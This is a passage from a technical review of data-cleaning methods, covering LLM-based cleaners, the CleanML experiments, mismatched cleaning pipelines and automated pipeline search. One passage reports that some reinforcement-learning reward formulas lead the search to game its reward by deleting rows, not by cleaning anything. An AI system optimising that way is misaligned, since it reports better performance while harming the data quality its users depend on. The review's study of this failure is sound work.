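| TabClean, whole table | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Renaming hurt detection less than repair. On the syllable names, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still detected errors with an F1 of 0.73 but usually failed to give the correct value. A separate test found no sign that the models had memorised rows of the benchmarks, so their advantage on the original table seems to come from general knowledge of real hospitals. A language model's general knowledge covers few of a bank's customers, so the bank's table is more like the renamed versions than the original.

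Baran, an ensemble from 2020, did as well on invented names as on real ones, but the researchers gave it the positions of the wrong cells, and it could copy the right value from another row about the same hospital. The language models received 20 rows about different hospitals. When Baran and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both had those 20 rows, the error positions and 20 corrected examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.75 on the syllable names and Baran scored 0.28. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from the information each system had. The researchers also ran the language models with reasoning switched off or set low, and did not test Claude or Gemini, so the strongest current models may do better.

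A model's world knowledge can also lead it to change correct data. Yang and colleagues assigned false directors to well-known films, such as Stanley Kubrick to *Taken*, and treated these as the values a cleaner should preserve. Under an ordinary cleaning prompt, the four commercial models changed 68% to 100% of the assigned directors to the real ones. When the prompt put the table's evidence first, GPT-6.1-Sol changed none of 57, but Qwen3.8-Max still changed 23. A company whose records deliberately differ from public sources should therefore state which source takes priority and check the cells that the model changed.

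The benchmarks contain errors that distort the scores. In Rayyan, a table of medical articles, a conversion typical of spreadsheet software had corrupted the dates used as correct answers, turning 1/1/13 into 1/13/01. TabClean received credit for 461 repairs on this table, but 434 of them reproduced this conversion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received no credit for correcting a journal's identification number to match the medical database PubMed.

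## Checking whether cleaning helped, and what the review found missing

After cleaning a dataset, a team can check whether the cleaning method found the errors and whether the downstream model predicts better. A method can pass one check and fail the other. It might repair hundreds of misspelled names that the model doesn't use, or raise the model's score by deleting correct records that were hard to predict.

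### Counting errors and testing the model

Counting the errors a method finds requires knowing which cells are wrong. Suppose 20 of a table's 1,000 cells are wrong. A detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 98%. A second detector flags 30 cells, 15 of them correctly. Its 15 false alarms and 5 missed errors make 20 mistakes, so its accuracy is also 98%. But its recall is 75%, compared with zero for the first detector, and it has a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.60.

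Most papers in the group's literature review report precision, recall and F1, and many also report accuracy. According to Côté and colleagues, only some feature-cleaning papers measured the effect on a downstream model. Papers on label cleaning, where the only goal is often a better model, did so more often.

Testing the model does not require a list of the errors, but it does require trustworthy test data, and everything except the cleaning has to stay the same. Bendinelli and colleagues, for example, kept the training procedure fixed so that their language models could improve the score only by correcting the data. *REIN* (2023), a benchmark of cleaning methods, uses both checks but notes that datasets with known errors are hard to find, especially ones that also suit a machine learning task.

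### Cleaning does not always improve a model

In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) used 14 real datasets to test the effect of cleaning. They covered missing values, outliers, duplicates, wrong labels and inconsistencies, such as "CA" and "California" in the same column. They tried several automatic cleaning methods for most of these errors and trained seven standard types of classification model.

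For each combination, they split the data into training and test sets in 20 different ways and compared the scores with and without cleaning. They then used a statistical test to determine whether cleaning had helped, hurt or made no significant difference. Running many such tests produces false discoveries. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, if cleaning has no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To limit these errors, they used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of the effects accepted as significant are false.

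| Error | Experiments | Model improved | No significant difference | Model got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistencies | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Cleaning raised the score in 423 of the 1,204 experiments (35%) and lowered it in 168 (14%). For missing values, the experiments compared filling them in against deleting the incomplete rows, because the models could not train on empty cells.

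Removing duplicates often harmed the model because the detectors wrongly flagged different records as copies and deleted useful data. ZeroER, the more aggressive of the two detectors, made the model worse in 34% of experiments, compared with 11% for a simple rule that flags repeated values in a column where every value should be unique.

The row for wrong labels combines two different results. Cleaning the test labels raised the score in 75% of experiments, but cleaning the training labels raised it in only 19% and lowered it in 22%. Correcting test labels changes the score without changing the model, so the results for training labels better indicate whether cleaning improved the model.

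For these experiments, Li and colleagues used cleanlab, a program based on confident learning. Only the Clothing dataset had real labelling mistakes. The researchers created the mistakes in the other datasets by changing correct labels. On Clothing, cleanlab made the model worse in 9 of 14 experiments. Correcting the labels by hand produced a better model than the best one from automatic cleaning.

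The effect also depended heavily on the dataset. Filling in missing values beat deleting rows in 86% of experiments on a US census table, but in only 6% on a table of Airbnb listings, where the choice rarely mattered. HoloClean, an advanced repair system, had no clear advantage over simple methods such as filling in a column's average. Using separate validation data to choose the model and cleaning method eliminated the harm from outlier cleaning, but for duplicates, three of eight choices made this way still made the model worse.

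Most of the datasets in *CleanML* had no correct version, so each cleaning method also cleaned the test data used to judge it. If a method makes the same mistake in the training and test data, a model can learn the mistake and still score well. The cleaning methods and models are also from 2019 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even so, cleaning did harm often enough that a team should keep the original data and train a model on it for comparison.

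### When training and test data receive different cleaning

Companies often change how they clean incoming data without retraining the model, since retraining is expensive. Nevin (2025) examined the consequences in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, using two of the *CleanML* datasets. The models predicted a person's age in the census dataset and a listing's price in the Airbnb dataset.

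The study used 3 cleaning pipelines (sequences of cleaning steps) for the census table and 98 for the Airbnb table. Nevin trained three types of model on every cleaned version of the training data and tested each model on every cleaned version of the test data. Repeating this for 20 random splits required training more than 6,000 models.

Cleaning the test data differently could affect the score much more than cleaning the training data differently. Using the same pipeline for both was often not the best choice. For random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, a training pipeline different from the test pipeline did best on 93 of the 98 Airbnb test sets, and the difference was statistically significant in 87 cases. For gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, the differences were not significant.

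These counts make matching look worse than it is. The matching pipeline was only one of 98 candidates, so it would rarely come first even if all of them were equally good. Nevin also chose each winner on the same 20 splits that the significance test used, which favours the winner. However, six training pipelines accounted for all 98 best results, so some pipelines probably had a real advantage.

A higher score can also mean that the test has become easier, as Nevin acknowledges. Some Airbnb pipelines replaced extreme prices with a typical one, even though the model had to predict price. Others deleted every listing with a missing value, and gradient boosting models scored higher on all of those test sets than on any of the others. A bank could raise its score by deleting applicants who gave no age, but it would still have to decide whether to lend to them. It is safer to compare cleaning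 methods on one fixed test set that a person has checked and that includes the difficult cases.

Deleting incomplete rows can also affect some groups more than others. In the census table, 6.8% of the records of White people had a missing value, compared with 9.8% for Black people and 13.9% for Asian people and Pacific Islanders. A single average score would not show that a pipeline had removed a larger share of the smaller groups' records.

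### Searching for the best sequence of tools

When a dataset contains several kinds of error, the order of the repairs can change the result. Suppose the age column in the bank's table contains 29, 35, 41, 410 (a typing error) and one empty cell. If the bank first fills the empty cell with the average, it enters about 129. If it removes the 410 first, it enters 35.

Cleaning more kinds of errors can make a model worse. On two datasets with inconsistencies and duplicates, Li and colleagues got a worse model when they cleaned both than when they cleaned only the inconsistencies. Some researchers therefore let a program search for the best sequence of cleaning tools, usually by training a model on the cleaned data and measuring its performance.

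Krishnan and Wu (2019) used beam search. The program tries each tool on the original table, keeps the few versions with the best results, tries each tool on those, and repeats. With ten tools, three steps and three versions kept each time, it scores 70 (10 + 30 + 30) of the 1,110 possible sequences of up to three steps. However, it may discard a tool that does little by itself but makes a later tool work much better.

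Learn2Clean, which Laure Berti-Equille published in 2019, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each action applies one tool, and the reward is the change in the model's performance. This early version chose the next tool based only on the last one it had applied, not on the condition of the table.

Model performance is a convenient goal because the number of errors in a real dataset is usually unknown, but it is a poor substitute for data quality. If a clerk mislabelled drivers in both the training and the test data, repairing only the training labels would lower the score, so the search would reject a correct repair. A search may also miss errors that do not affect this particular model, and so can ranking records for human review.

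The program may learn to raise its reward without cleaning anything. In *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models*, Berti-Equille (2026) compared seven reward formulas on ten datasets and found that three of the formulas favoured useless strategies such as deleting rows. If a pipeline deletes every incomplete row, the remaining table has no missing values, and the model may score well because only easy cases are left.

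Berti-Equille's new system cleans data for TabPFN v2, a model trained on millions of artificial datasets that can make predictions on a new table without further training. The system bases its choices on nine measurements, including the share of missing values and which kinds of tool it has already used, and its reward penalises the loss of rows. This reward and an older type, based on a random forest, led to the same pipeline only 31% of the time, but accuracy was about the same. Berti-Equille also rebuilt two rival search methods, and neither materially improved accuracy over leaving the data uncleaned. Most of the errors in these experiments were artificial, so the results may differ on naturally dirty data.

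### What the review found missing

Côté and colleagues identified four problems that affect several kinds of cleaning.

Researchers need datasets with labelled errors, but few exist, and many papers reuse the same ones, such as tables of hospitals, flights and beers. The review identifies a central collection only for entity matching. Some papers cite an earlier paper that used the data instead of saying where to obtain it. Other researchers add artificial errors to clean data.

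Most cells in a typical table are correct, and most pairs of records are not duplicates, so there are few examples of errors for training a model to find them. Researchers often create more by corrupting clean records (a form of data augmentation), but unrealistic examples can make the model worse.

The review found that tools for data cleaning were poor. Only 20 of the 101 papers came with a replication package, the code and data needed to repeat the work. These packages can be hard to install, and each works differently. The review found one open library meant to bring cleaning methods together, OpenClean, but nobody except its creators had contributed to it in two years.

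Most methods address only one kind of error, and the review found little research on how one cleaning step affects the next. Correcting misspelled names, for example, might make duplicates easier to find.

The authors also found that 92 of the 101 papers describe methods that need no human help beyond labelled examples. In practice, experts often take part because automatic cleaning makes mistakes. The review offers 24 recommendations, which its authors group around six themes:

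| Theme | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Find good settings automatically and filter out invalid examples |
| Public datasets | Publish datasets with labelled real errors, collect them in one place and classify the errors |
| Tools | Add new methods to a shared public library, and have journal reviewers encourage this |
| Large language models | Compare prompts and ways of turning tables into text, and share models trained for cleaning |
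| Holistic cleaning | Clean several kinds of error together and study how the steps affect each other |
| Interactive cleaning | Develop methods that use an expert's feedback |

### What newer work has supplied

Work on language models, including systems such as TabClean, has already gone well beyond the papers the review could cover. Progress on the other themes has been more uneven.

*Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) added to the supply of real errors with 2,400 labelled columns from real spreadsheets and databases. The labels cover only values that look wrong within their own column, so they would include a misspelled city name but not a duplicate customer or a loan recorded with the wrong outcome.

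Other researchers are trying to make artificial errors more realistic. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) describes a language model that learns from naturally occurring errors and generates similar ones. This could help with testing and data augmentation, although the generated errors can only be as varied as the real ones the model learned from.

*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) still uses simpler artificial errors: typos, missing values, swapped cells and random noise, added to 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells in ten clean datasets. Such high error rates can make a detector look better than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector finds 75% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct cells. Its precision is about 94% when 30% of the cells are wrong, but only 43% when 2% are.

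Because the cleaning code from *CleanML* was shared, Nevin could run the 2025 study with a slightly altered version of it. *CURED* (2026) demonstrates several connected tools, including tab-err, a Python package that produces realistic errors, and a cleaning method with statistical guarantees. The paper mentions maintaining tab-err's error types as possible future work. These tools help researchers test and compare methods, but they do not replace the shared library of cleaning methods that Côté and colleagues wanted.

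Research on cleaning several kinds of error together has advanced less. Berti-Equille's new system chooses among tools that fill in missing values, treat outliers and rescale numbers. None of these can correct a misspelled city, a wrong label or a duplicate record. The system also scores a sequence of repairs only by its final effect on the model, so it does not show how one repair affects another.

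Ordinary spreadsheet users can now clean data interactively. Chen and colleagues describe a Microsoft Excel feature that shows possible errors as "suggestion cards" for the user to review and accept. Their own method could extend such features because it learns general rules from large collections of tables, so the user does not have to write any. For example, if at least 85% of a column's values look like country names, one rule flags any value that scores close to zero as a country, such as the misspelling "Liechstein". *Help the machine to help you* (2025) goes further by asking people to clean and refine data about themselves, which gives the task to someone who may know the right answer.

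People can also disagree about how to clean the same data. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) gives the example of a class project at the University of California, Berkeley, in which graduate students received the same medical dataset, instructions and advice from an emergency doctor. Each had to clean the data and use it to build a rule for recommending CT scans. A team that relies on expert cleaning could check for such disagreement by having two people clean the same sample separately, then comparing their corrections and the resulting models.
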